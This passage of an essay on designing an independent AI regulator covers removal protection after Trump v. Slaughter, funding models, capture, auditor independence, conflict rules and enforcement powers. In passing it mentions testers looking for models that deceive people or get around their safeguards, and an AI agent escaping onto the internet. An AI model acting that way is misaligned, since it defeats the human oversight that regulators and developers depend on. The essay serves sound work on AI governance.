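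*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) sets out 25 criteria for scoring a country's whole system of AI regulation. Under the criterion on institutional capacity, evaluators assess the responsible body's independence separately from its mandate, staff and funding. Under the criterion on accountability, they assess whether anyone independent oversees those who build and use AI. They score each item from 1 (a search finds no relevant provision) to 5 (the provision specifies who acts, how and with what review), and must cite the text that justifies the score.

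The framework rates documents, so a carefully drafted law can score well even if the authorities barely enforce it, as Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge. They have not yet applied it to any country's full set of policies. They also require a cutoff date for each assessment, because a court can change the effect of a law without changing its wording, as the US Supreme Court did to dozens of statutes in June 2026.

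### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

For ninety years, American law offered the best-known example of removal protection. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress gave similar protection to members of many other commissions. The Court first removed this protection from agencies with a single head, striking it down for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020 and the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2021, as the law firm Paul, Weiss recounts.

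In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the statute's grounds for dismissal and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

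Chief Justice Roberts reasoned from the opening of Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can carry out the laws alone, but in the majority's view those who help "exercise the President's power, not their own", so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC exercises executive power by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own proceedings, and suing in federal court. An AI regulator with the power to set rules and issue stop orders (legally binding orders to delay, restrict or end a deployment or a training run) would do the same kind of work.

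Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the dissenters pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also predicted "chaos" over the questions the majority had left open. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that they named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an obvious model for an AI safety regulator, among the bodies whose heads the president could now dismiss.

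On the same day, the Court protected one institution, the Federal Reserve, which is the American central bank. In *Trump v. Cook* it ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while her case continued. She has a fourteen-year term, and by statute she can be dismissed only "for cause". Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out three holdings: courts can review such a dismissal, the president must first give notice and a chance to respond, and the for-cause protection is constitutional. The Court did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify removing her.

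The majority explained the difference by history. Congress created the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and a Second Bank later, and presidents did not fully control either. The Federal Reserve follows in that tradition. Justice Barrett, who was in the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should escape the rule. The exception is unlikely to help an AI regulator, because the regulator's supporters could not point to any comparable body from the founding period.

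### What Congress can still do

The AI bills now in Congress mostly put the regulator's work inside an existing department. One approach would give it to a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in the Commerce Department. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would place a testing program in the Department of Energy, under the energy secretary.

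A Senate-confirmed assistant secretary would have a firmer position than the director of CAISI, the department's current testing center. Senators could question the nominee in public and reject someone unqualified or too close to a developer. But the president could dismiss the assistant secretary the day after confirmation, and the commerce secretary, who also promotes American technology companies, could give the assistant secretary instructions. A president can also generally fill a vacant post without a Senate vote by naming an acting official for 210 days, which is long enough for that official to decide on several generations of models.

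Congress has more freedom over how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules, such as those for making regulations. Congress could require an AI regulator to publish its test results and reasons before it clears a model. It could also create a commission and require a quorum for decisions, or a supermajority that the president's party could not supply alone.

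If stop orders required a supermajority, a single member could block one and let a dangerous release go ahead. A better rule would let the chair issue a temporary stop order alone, but require a supermajority to clear a model against the testers' advice. The law should count vacant seats when calculating the supermajority, because a president could otherwise dismiss the members who disagreed and win the vote among those left. Even then, a president could paralyze the commission by leaving seats empty, so the law would also have to specify what happens to a model while the commission cannot make a decision.

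Congress could also separate testing from enforcement. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reads the opinion as leaving room for protected officials in agencies of the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is an existing example. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a fifteen-year term. A similar AI testing office could examine models and publish its findings, and a department under the president would decide whether to act on them.

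This is probably the strongest protection still available for the head of an American testing body, but only if the body evaluates and does not regulate. It is also uncertain whether such an office could force a company to hand over a model, because the Court described carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power. Protecting a chief tester inside a department is even riskier. The Court has long allowed some limits on removing "inferior officers", who answer to a department head, but the Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* puts those limits in doubt.

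Congress could also plan for the courts striking down the regulator's removal protection. When the Supreme Court has found such protections unconstitutional, it has usually deleted the clause and left the rest of the law in force. That would leave a powerful AI regulator under the president's direct control, which Congress might never have chosen to create. Justice Gorsuch raised this worry about existing agencies in his concurring opinion. An AI statute could include a fallback that applies if the protection is struck down, such as allowing the regulator to clear a model against its testers' advice only after notifying Congress. Lawmakers would have to agree on the fallback in advance, because a president is likely to veto any later attempt to take the power back.

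### One statute under three legal systems

Suppose a legislature passes a short statute creating an AI regulator that has a single head and can issue both rules and stop orders. The head serves a six-year term, and the government can dismiss them only for cause. On Gilardi's index, the term would score 0.80 and the removal protection 0.67, but how well those clauses protect the head's independence depends on the country.

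| Clause | United States | United Kingdom | EU member state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Six-year term | Survives only as a maximum | Survives until Parliament changes it | Survives, and ending it early may breach EU law |
| Dismissal only for cause | Fails | Survives, and courts can enforce it | Survives, and courts can enforce it |

In the United States, the removal clause would have failed even before *Slaughter*, because the Supreme Court had already ruled against such clauses for agencies with a single head. The head would still have to leave or win reappointment after six years, but the president could remove them at any time.

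British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so the whole statute would stand, and a judge could overturn a dismissal made without proper cause. But any later Parliament can repeal the statute by a simple majority, which the government usually has. Repeal does at least require a public debate and votes in both Houses, neither of which ministers needed when they announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office.

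An EU country could pass the same statute, and EU law would add some support. The AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", so a minister who dictated the result of a case would put the country in breach. But the Act does not prescribe a term of office or grounds for dismissal, which leaves countries considerable room. In Spain, for example, the president of AESIA, the AI supervisory agency, is also the secretary of state for AI in the ministry the agency answers to.

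European data protection law is stricter because it requires "complete independence". In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken that law by ending its data protection commissioner's six-year term early when it replaced his office with a new authority. It is unsettled whether the AI Act's weaker wording would protect an AI regulator in the same way. For some sensitive uses of AI, including police and border control, the Act requires countries to appoint their data protection authority, or a body that meets similar conditions, as the regulator.

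The AI Act's duty of independence applies to national authorities but not to the EU AI Office, whose head is a Commission official working under a politician, the commissioner for technology. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which protects the Office well from national ministers. The Office has much less protection from the Commission itself, which also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States. During trade talks, a commissioner could go easy on an American developer without dismissing anyone.

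The EU could move the Office's work to a separate agency whose director had a fixed term. However, since the 1958 *Meroni* case, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions can give such agencies. A separate agency could probably decide whether a model met defined criteria, but its decisions would be more open to legal challenge if it made broad choices about acceptable risk.

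### Independence without unaccountable power

Protecting a regulator's head from elected politicians also makes the head less accountable to voters. In his concurrence, Gorsuch quotes Woodrow Wilson, an early advocate of rule by insulated experts, who described the people as "selfish, ignorant, timid, stubborn, or foolish". The *Slaughter* majority argued that when one elected president is responsible for the executive, voters know whom to blame for its mistakes. It added that agencies free of the president's control tend to become more dependent on Congress. The objection about accountability is serious for an AI regulator because its mistakes would affect the whole country.

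However, voters can blame a politician only for a decision they know about. If a minister quietly persuades a regulator to ignore a test result, the public will mistake the decision for an expert judgment and won't know to hold the minister responsible. Political control also hurts businesses. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, a commentary from an American think tank, warns that closer White House review can tie regulation to shifting political priorities, and argues that companies and consumers need predictable rules.

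The best answer to the objection is to limit what the independent head decides. How much risk a country should accept in return for the benefits of AI is a question of values, which experts have no special claim to answer. The House of Commons business committee would leave it to a government accountable to Parliament. The head would decide whether a particular model exceeds the limit, which is mainly a question of fact and should not depend on a minister's preferences. For example, Parliament might ban companies from releasing any model that gives a person without scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the regulator would test whether a given model gives such help.

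Factual findings about a model also involve value judgments, because tests rarely give certain answers and someone must decide what "substantial help" means and how much doubt is tolerable. If the statute doesn't settle these questions, the regulator's head will, in effect setting policy. Parliament can limit this discretion by deciding who bears the burden of proof. It could require developers to show that the most capable models are safe, and require the regulator to show that a less capable model is dangerous.

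The head must still answer for how they use the power that remains. An annual report and regular hearings let a legislature question the regulator's record, including any releases it delayed without good reason. Gilardi's index and Hanretty and Koop's version of it both treat reporting to the government as a loss of independence, with a smaller loss if the report is for information only than if the government must approve it. Reporting to the legislature carries less risk, as long as its members cannot use hearings to demand a particular result in a pending case.

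Publishing the reasons for an individual decision lets outsiders check it. The reasons should include the legal test, the evidence, the main uncertainties and any disagreement among the testers. The regulator may have to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it can show the full version to a few legislators with security clearance. Published reasons also make it easier for a developer to challenge an order in court.

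An audit can find patterns that individual decisions do not reveal. A national audit office could check a sample of cases, including those in which the regulator did nothing, to see whether it applied the same standard to each developer. It could also compare the dates of ministers' contacts with the regulator against the dates of its decisions. If the regulator cleared several models shortly after a call from a minister, the auditors would have reason to investigate, even if the published reasons for each decision looked sound.

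### A minister who wants a model cleared before an election

Suppose British law forbids releasing any AI model if an amateur could bypass its safeguards and obtain a working cyberattack on a hospital. Ministers have promised that a new British-built model will answer patients' questions from the first of next month, a week before a general election. The regulator's testers get past the model's safeguards in an afternoon. The health secretary calls the head of the regulator and asks them to approve its release.

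The head can refuse because the minister cannot give instructions in an individual case, dismiss the head for refusing, or offer or withhold a second term. The call goes into the public record. The minister may still ask the testers to repeat the work, offer them more staff, or argue that they have misread the law. The same rules would apply to a minister who wanted a foreign rival's model blocked before the election.

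The minister could also argue that the legal limit is too strict, because patients are suffering while the model is held back. The minister may be right, but this is a political argument, so the proper course is to ask Parliament to change the limit for every developer. However, Parliament dissolves 25 working days before a general election, so it could not pass the change in time. The statute could therefore let ministers override the regulator in an emergency, in writing and with published reasons, until the new Parliament votes. Similarly, British civil servants who object to a spending decision can already ask the minister for a written direction, which the department normally publishes.

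Letting a minister override the regulator makes the minister openly responsible, and it may be safer than an absolute ban on overrides that ministers would try to evade. But an override suits only decisions that a later Parliament can reverse, so the statute should not allow one for open-weight releases.

The case is harder if the testers succeed only once in forty attempts, and only with a specialist's help. The head must then judge whether an amateur could do the same, and two honest experts might disagree. Protection from removal means the minister has to challenge the evidence in public instead of replacing the person who assessed it, though it doesn't guarantee that the head's judgment is correct.

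An American president would not face that obstacle, and could dismiss the regulator's head that afternoon and appoint an acting successor who cleared the model by evening. If Congress had required the regulator to publish its test results before clearing any model, voters would at least know what the testers had found.

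## Keeping the regulator independent of the companies

A regulator may still depend on the companies it oversees even if no minister can dismiss its head. It can drift towards serving its industry, a process known as capture, without bribes or bad faith. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A captured AI regulator might therefore be too lenient with the largest developers, and might also be needlessly strict with their smaller rivals. A decision in a developer's favor is not a sign of capture if the test results support it.

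Money is the most obvious way companies can influence a regulator, because a regulator that depends on their payments may fear losing them. Companies also hold information that the regulator lacks, such as training records and logs of internal incidents, and can choose what to share. They employ most of the people who could work for the regulator, and a tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason to go easy on it. A company that chooses who tests its model can also pick someone lenient. These problems need separate remedies. For example, replacing industry fees with tax money does not give the regulator access to files that a developer withholds.

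### The proposal for a "FINRA for AI"

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the industry pays for such organizations and that a government agency can direct them or veto their actions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has these powers over FINRA. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and a public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

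In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body that would choose a set of benchmarks and class any model scoring above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". The model's developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

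Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model, foreign or American, open or closed, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger grew. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money, because skilled testers and large amounts of computing power are expensive. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the board to have an independent majority and the body to be operating before the end of the year.

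Secret tests and an independent majority would both reduce the companies' influence. But during the voluntary stage any developer could withhold its money, its models or both, and Hassabis gave no date for the stage to end. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said the plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory testing, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

FINRA's record is mixed. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that at least 13 firms qualified for FINRA's "restricted" label for high-risk brokerages in its first year, when FINRA applied it to none. The gap is large, but SLCG is not a neutral source because it advises law firms in securities disputes, and its count relied on public information.

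The White House was considering a similar plan. According to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the president's chief of staff was reviewing it. The regulator's funding was still undecided. Thomas sees an advantage in this structure after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president can dismiss the SEC's commissioners but not the board of a private nonprofit. However, Thomas would let independent governors take their seats only if a majority of the industry governors also approved them, which would give the companies a veto over the people whose job is to check them.

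Government officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, but the plan then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The industry was also divided. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body, as Gold (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported his criticism and OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September that the three companies were pursuing Hassabis's idea together.

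Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a private body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They modeled it on FINRA, but a statute requires brokers to join FINRA, and a government agency can overrule it. Without such a statute or agency, the new body could not compel Meta or a Chinese developer to submit a model, and its founders could leave after an unwelcome result.

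### The Council on Foreign Relations critique

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a FINRA-style body could work. Their article, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published in July 2026, concerns five problems that the proposals left unresolved:

- Independence: industry money creates conflicts of interest, and a public majority on the board may not cure them if its members acquire new ties to the industry.
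- National security: a body with early access to every leading model would be a major target for spies, and some of its findings would be secret.
- Legitimacy: allied governments may not accept an American body that industry funds, and the public may distrust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- Access and talent: companies grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and employ most of the experts.
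- Measurement: no settled science exists for assessing frontier models, and a certificate soon goes out of date when a model keeps changing.

Their main advice is to separate the organization and funding of three functions: specification, infrastructure and evaluation. For a test of whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons, the specification defines how much help is too much. The infrastructure is the software and secure computers that testers use. Evaluation means running the test on a particular model and judging the result.

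Nguyen and colleagues would fund specifications only with money from outside the industry. AI companies could pay for infrastructure, such as secure computers, through an engineering body like MLCommons, which maintains shared benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. For instance, RAND, a research institute with expertise in national security, could be paired with a civil liberties group. Under this arrangement, companies that paid for the infrastructure would have no say over the pass mark.

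The separation may be harder to maintain than it looks. Engineers from the companies could build testing software that measures hacking well and persuasion badly, so evaluators would find more of the hacking problems. Evaluators should be free to add their own tools. They also need money, and the article recommends multi-year agreements that tie company funding to model access, including access to internal models, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. Such an agreement is safer than an annual donation, but it eventually ends, and the company will negotiate the next one with an evaluator that needs its money. A statute could require both payment and access without an end date.

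### General taxation, a flat levy and a fee per submission

Suppose a regulator needs £60 million a year to oversee six developers, which together submit 20 models a year for testing. The money could come from general taxation, a flat levy of £10 million on each developer, or a fee of £3 million for each submission. The table shows what happens if the regulator makes a strict decision and one developer leaves the country, taking five submissions a year with it. It also shows what happens if the regulator fails four models and the developers resubmit them.

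| Regulator's yearly income | General taxation | Flat levy | Fee per submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a normal year | £60m | £60m | £60m |
| After one developer leaves | £60m | £50m | £45m |
| With four repeat submissions | £60m | £60m | £72m |

A fee per submission gives the regulator a reason to please the developers that submit most often, because it could lose a quarter of its income when one of them leaves. The regulator also earns £12 million by failing four models, so a developer might suspect its motives even when the models deserved to fail. It earns nothing from investigating a model already in use, which makes that work easy to neglect.

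Under the flat levy, the regulator would not earn more from extra submissions, but it would still lose £10 million if a developer left. The levy also favors large companies, since Google could easily afford a charge that could bankrupt a start-up. Funding the regulator through general taxation would end its financial dependence on developers, but ministers could cut its budget.

A statute can correct the levy's main weakness by fixing the total and letting each company's share change. If six developers split a £60 million levy equally and one left, the other five would pay £12 million each and the regulator would lose nothing. The statute could also base each share on revenue, so that a start-up paid much less than Google. The regulator would then have little financial reason to favor any company, as long as the legislature fixed the total for several years at a time.

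Thomas would instead charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of spending on computing. The charge would spread the cost widely and raise money from the use of foreign and open-weight models on American computers. But it would dilute the biggest companies' influence less than it first appears, because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop models.

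### Evidence from medicines, bonds and aircraft

American drugmakers have helped pay for the FDA's reviews of their products since 1992. The agency charges more than $4 million for a typical new drug application, whether or not it approves the drug, and such fees cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of its work on human medicines. The money paid for more reviewers, and approvals became faster. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that about 3.1 percent of new drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 had left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 percent of those approved between 1993 and 2000. The difference is small and depends on which years one compares, so it is weak evidence that fees made the FDA careless.

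The fees drugmakers pay the FDA did affect how the agency could spend its time. For the first ten years, the law let the FDA use them to review new drugs but not to monitor drugs already on sale. The FDA also negotiates its performance goals with drugmakers every five years, before Congress renews the fees. In 2017 Congress cut application fees from about a third of fee revenue to a fifth. The rest now comes from an annual fee on approved products, which gives the FDA a steadier income and is more like a levy than a fee per submission.

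Credit-rating agencies have a worse record. These private firms judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the company that sells a bond usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. Nguyen and colleagues call this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given that rating that year.

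A collapse in house prices would have caused many downgrades regardless of who paid the rating agencies. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, isolated the effect of payment by studying corporate bonds from the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Until then, Moody's gave higher ratings on average. When Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This is good evidence that who pays affects judgments, even among professionals with a reputation to protect.

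The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a company's employees. The Federal Aviation Administration has long allowed Boeing staff to do some certification work on its behalf. Boeing added software to the MAX, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a reading from a single sensor. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

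A US House of Representatives committee found in its 2020 final report that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

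The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, so moving the delegated work into the government might not have prevented the crashes. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each company employee who does this work, and prohibited interference with them. An AI regulator that lets developers run some of its tests would need similar protections. It should also receive the raw results directly and give the developers' testers a confidential way to report pressure.

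### Independent verification organizations

An independent verification organization is a private body that the government approves to audit or test AI developers. It can draw on expertise outside government, but its independence depends on who licenses, selects and pays it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would require large developers to undergo two audits a year by these organizations. Zweifel-Keegan's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes the organizations as state-licensed and says CAISI, the government's testing center, would build and oversee the program. The draft would shield the organizations from liability and would not let any federal agency veto a model's release.

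By December, Congress had three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Neither Zweifel-Keegan nor Hashim and colleagues say who would choose and pay the verification organization for a particular audit.

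Who chooses the auditor matters more than whether the auditor is licensed. Suppose five organizations hold licenses and an audit is worth £2 million. If developers pick their own auditors, an organization that fails a developer's model can expect to lose the next contract to one of the other four. All five might compete to be lenient while still meeting the conditions of their licenses.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed the rules for a random group of factories to try to make auditors more independent. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. In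 the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several rules together, so it is unclear which mattered most. A dangerous ability in an AI model is also harder to measure than particulates, so rechecking an AI audit would cost more and be less conclusive. But the experiment strongly supports having the AI regulator assign the auditors, pay them from a levy and repeat a sample of their tests.

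American developers are about to hire auditors under much weaker rules. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that includes outside audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates, and each is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

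The deadline is therefore voluntary, though the White House negotiated it. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that a company can meet it by signing a contract with an auditor, since there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The companies also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January 2027. A board committee can press managers for answers, but its members owe their duties to the company.

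An auditor also needs enough access to find a problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a proper audit as one that verifies a developer's safety claims through deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. Even the best outside assessments of AI fall short of what is normal in older industries, partly because auditors see too little. The regulator should therefore set a minimum level of access as well as choose the auditor.

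The liability shield in the June draft would encourage small organizations to take on audits, which few would do if one missed fault could bankrupt them. It would also make it harder for developers to use the threat of a lawsuit to soften a critical report. But an auditor that can never be liable has less reason to be careful. The law could protect auditors who make honest mistakes but not those who conceal findings or sign off on tests they did not run.

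Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not have to compete for a developer's business, but they could still grow close to the people they work beside every day. Partly to prevent this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves the inspectors it stations at power plants between sites, and an AI regulator could do the same.

### Conflict-of-interest rules and the ARIA case

Matt Clifford chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, and used to advise the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he took a role at Anthropic. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about it. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the job a global lobbying role and said keeping both positions created "a clear conflict of interest".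 She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect companies' confidential information, and whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to resolve.

Onwurah did not accuse Clifford of misusing his position, and ARIA does not regulate Anthropic, but the case helps compare four common conflict-of-interest rules. Disclosure would require him to declare the job so that colleagues and the public could watch for bias, but it would not change his incentives. Recusal would remove him from decisions about Anthropic. It would work less well for decisions about a competitor or the agency's whole strategy, because Anthropic could gain or lose from those too.

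A waiting period would require an official who leaves the public body to wait, perhaps for a year, before joining a developer. Confidential information would lose some of its value in that time, and the official would have less reason to please a future employer. A waiting period does not help if the official holds both jobs at once. A share ownership rule would make officials sell any stake in companies that their decisions could affect. For an AI regulator, this rule should cover all developers and their main suppliers, since someone with shares in one developer can profit when the regulator delays a competitor's model.

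The head of an AI regulator should hold no job or shares in the industry, because the head cannot realistically step aside from half the regulator's work. Recusal is more practical for testers. If a regulator oversees six developers and has 24 testers, four from each developer, it can exclude the four who came from the developer under review and still have 20 for the case.

Critics of strict independence rules reply that such rules would leave nobody qualified to do the work. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Independent groups also have ties to these companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, receives free computing credits from some of the developers it works with.

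CAISI's recent history supports this objection. Collin Burns left Anthropic to lead the center in 2026, but the White House pushed him out after four days, according to The Next Web. Kahn attributes his removal to Burns's past work at Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and the head of the center's parent agency took over temporarily. Other political disputes were under way, so a conflict rule alone did not cause the turnover. But a ban on anyone who has ever worked for a developer would exclude many of the best candidates, including people who left because they thought their employer was careless.

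It is better to be strict about staff members' current interests in AI companies and more flexible about their past employment. A former Anthropic researcher could join the regulator after selling their shares, and stay out of Anthropic's cases for a year or two. Secondments, in which a company lends an employee to the regulator, are riskier because the employee expects to go back. Thomas would allow seconded staff on the committees that draft rules, to keep expertise up to date, while Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a career in itself. A regulator could let seconded staff explain how a system works but not let them set the pass mark or judge a model.

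Waiting periods after leaving can also make testers harder to recruit. A candidate might turn down the job if it meant a year barred from AI work without pay afterwards, particularly if developers already offer far more money. The regulator could pay a salary during that year and limit the ban to companies whose models the tester had examined. But that limit would still exclude a tester who had worked on every leading model from most of the industry.

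## The legal powers a regulator needs

An AI regulator with an independent head and unbiased testers may achieve little unless the law lets it examine models and act on what it finds. Britain's AISI tests models only when developers agree. The EU AI Office can demand information and access, and can press a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The United States has no comparable statute, but by December 2026 Congress had several bills that would let officials block a model, and the government had already used export law to make a developer withdraw two models.

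### Eight powers, from weakest to strongest

The weakest power is to receive notices and incident reports. A developer must tell the regulator when it trains or plans to release a powerful model, and must report events such as the theft of a model's weights within a set time. A regulator without this power may first hear of an accident from a journalist. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, the bill's June draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, and the July version cut this to 72 hours. The deadline matters because an AI agent that has escaped onto the internet could do a lot of damage in 15 days.

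A power to demand documents lets the regulator obtain what the developer has chosen not to send, such as failed tests, staff warnings and logs of a model's actions. Without it, the regulator has only the developer's account and may never learn of a result like the one Boeing employees did not pass on to the aviation regulator.

Even complete documents describe only the tests that the developer chose to run. A power of access lets the regulator's staff test the model themselves, including versions without safeguards and versions used only by the developer's staff. Without this power, a developer can decline to provide access, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI.

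Access to a model is of limited use if the developer sets the terms. A legal power to test lets the regulator choose the tests, repeat them as often as necessary and keep the results. Some models might give dangerous help in response to only one prompt in 10,000. If the developer allows 1,000 prompts, testers have about a 10 percent chance of seeing that failure. With 50,000 prompts, they would almost certainly see it.

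A power to order corrections lets the regulator make a developer fix a fault by a deadline. Without it, the regulator must either tolerate the fault or try to ban the whole product. Many faults need a smaller remedy, such as a better filter or a limit on who can use a feature.

If a regulator has the power to require approval before release, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, even if the review is delayed. Without this power, the regulator must find any danger and act before the release, and it cannot undo the release of an open-weight model if it finds the danger later. The disadvantage of requiring approval is that it also delays safe models.

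A regulator needs the power to issue stop orders even if it approves models in advance, because some dangers emerge only after release, and others arise inside the company before it applies for approval. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on the June draft, explains that without this power, a developer whose audit goes badly faces disclosure and penalties, but the release goes ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to a proposed framework in which CAISI would evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block any.

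Companies could ignore a regulator's other powers if it could not fine them, although a fine does not itself make a dangerous model safe. Fines also have to be large enough to matter. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would cost it less than 2 percent of that. Companies find it harder to dismiss a fine that rises with their revenue, or a prison sentence for managers who knowingly defy an order.

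### The EU AI Act's powers over general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, all developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, its developer must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce large-scale dangers, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can enforce these duties in four steps, with the AI Office doing most of the work:

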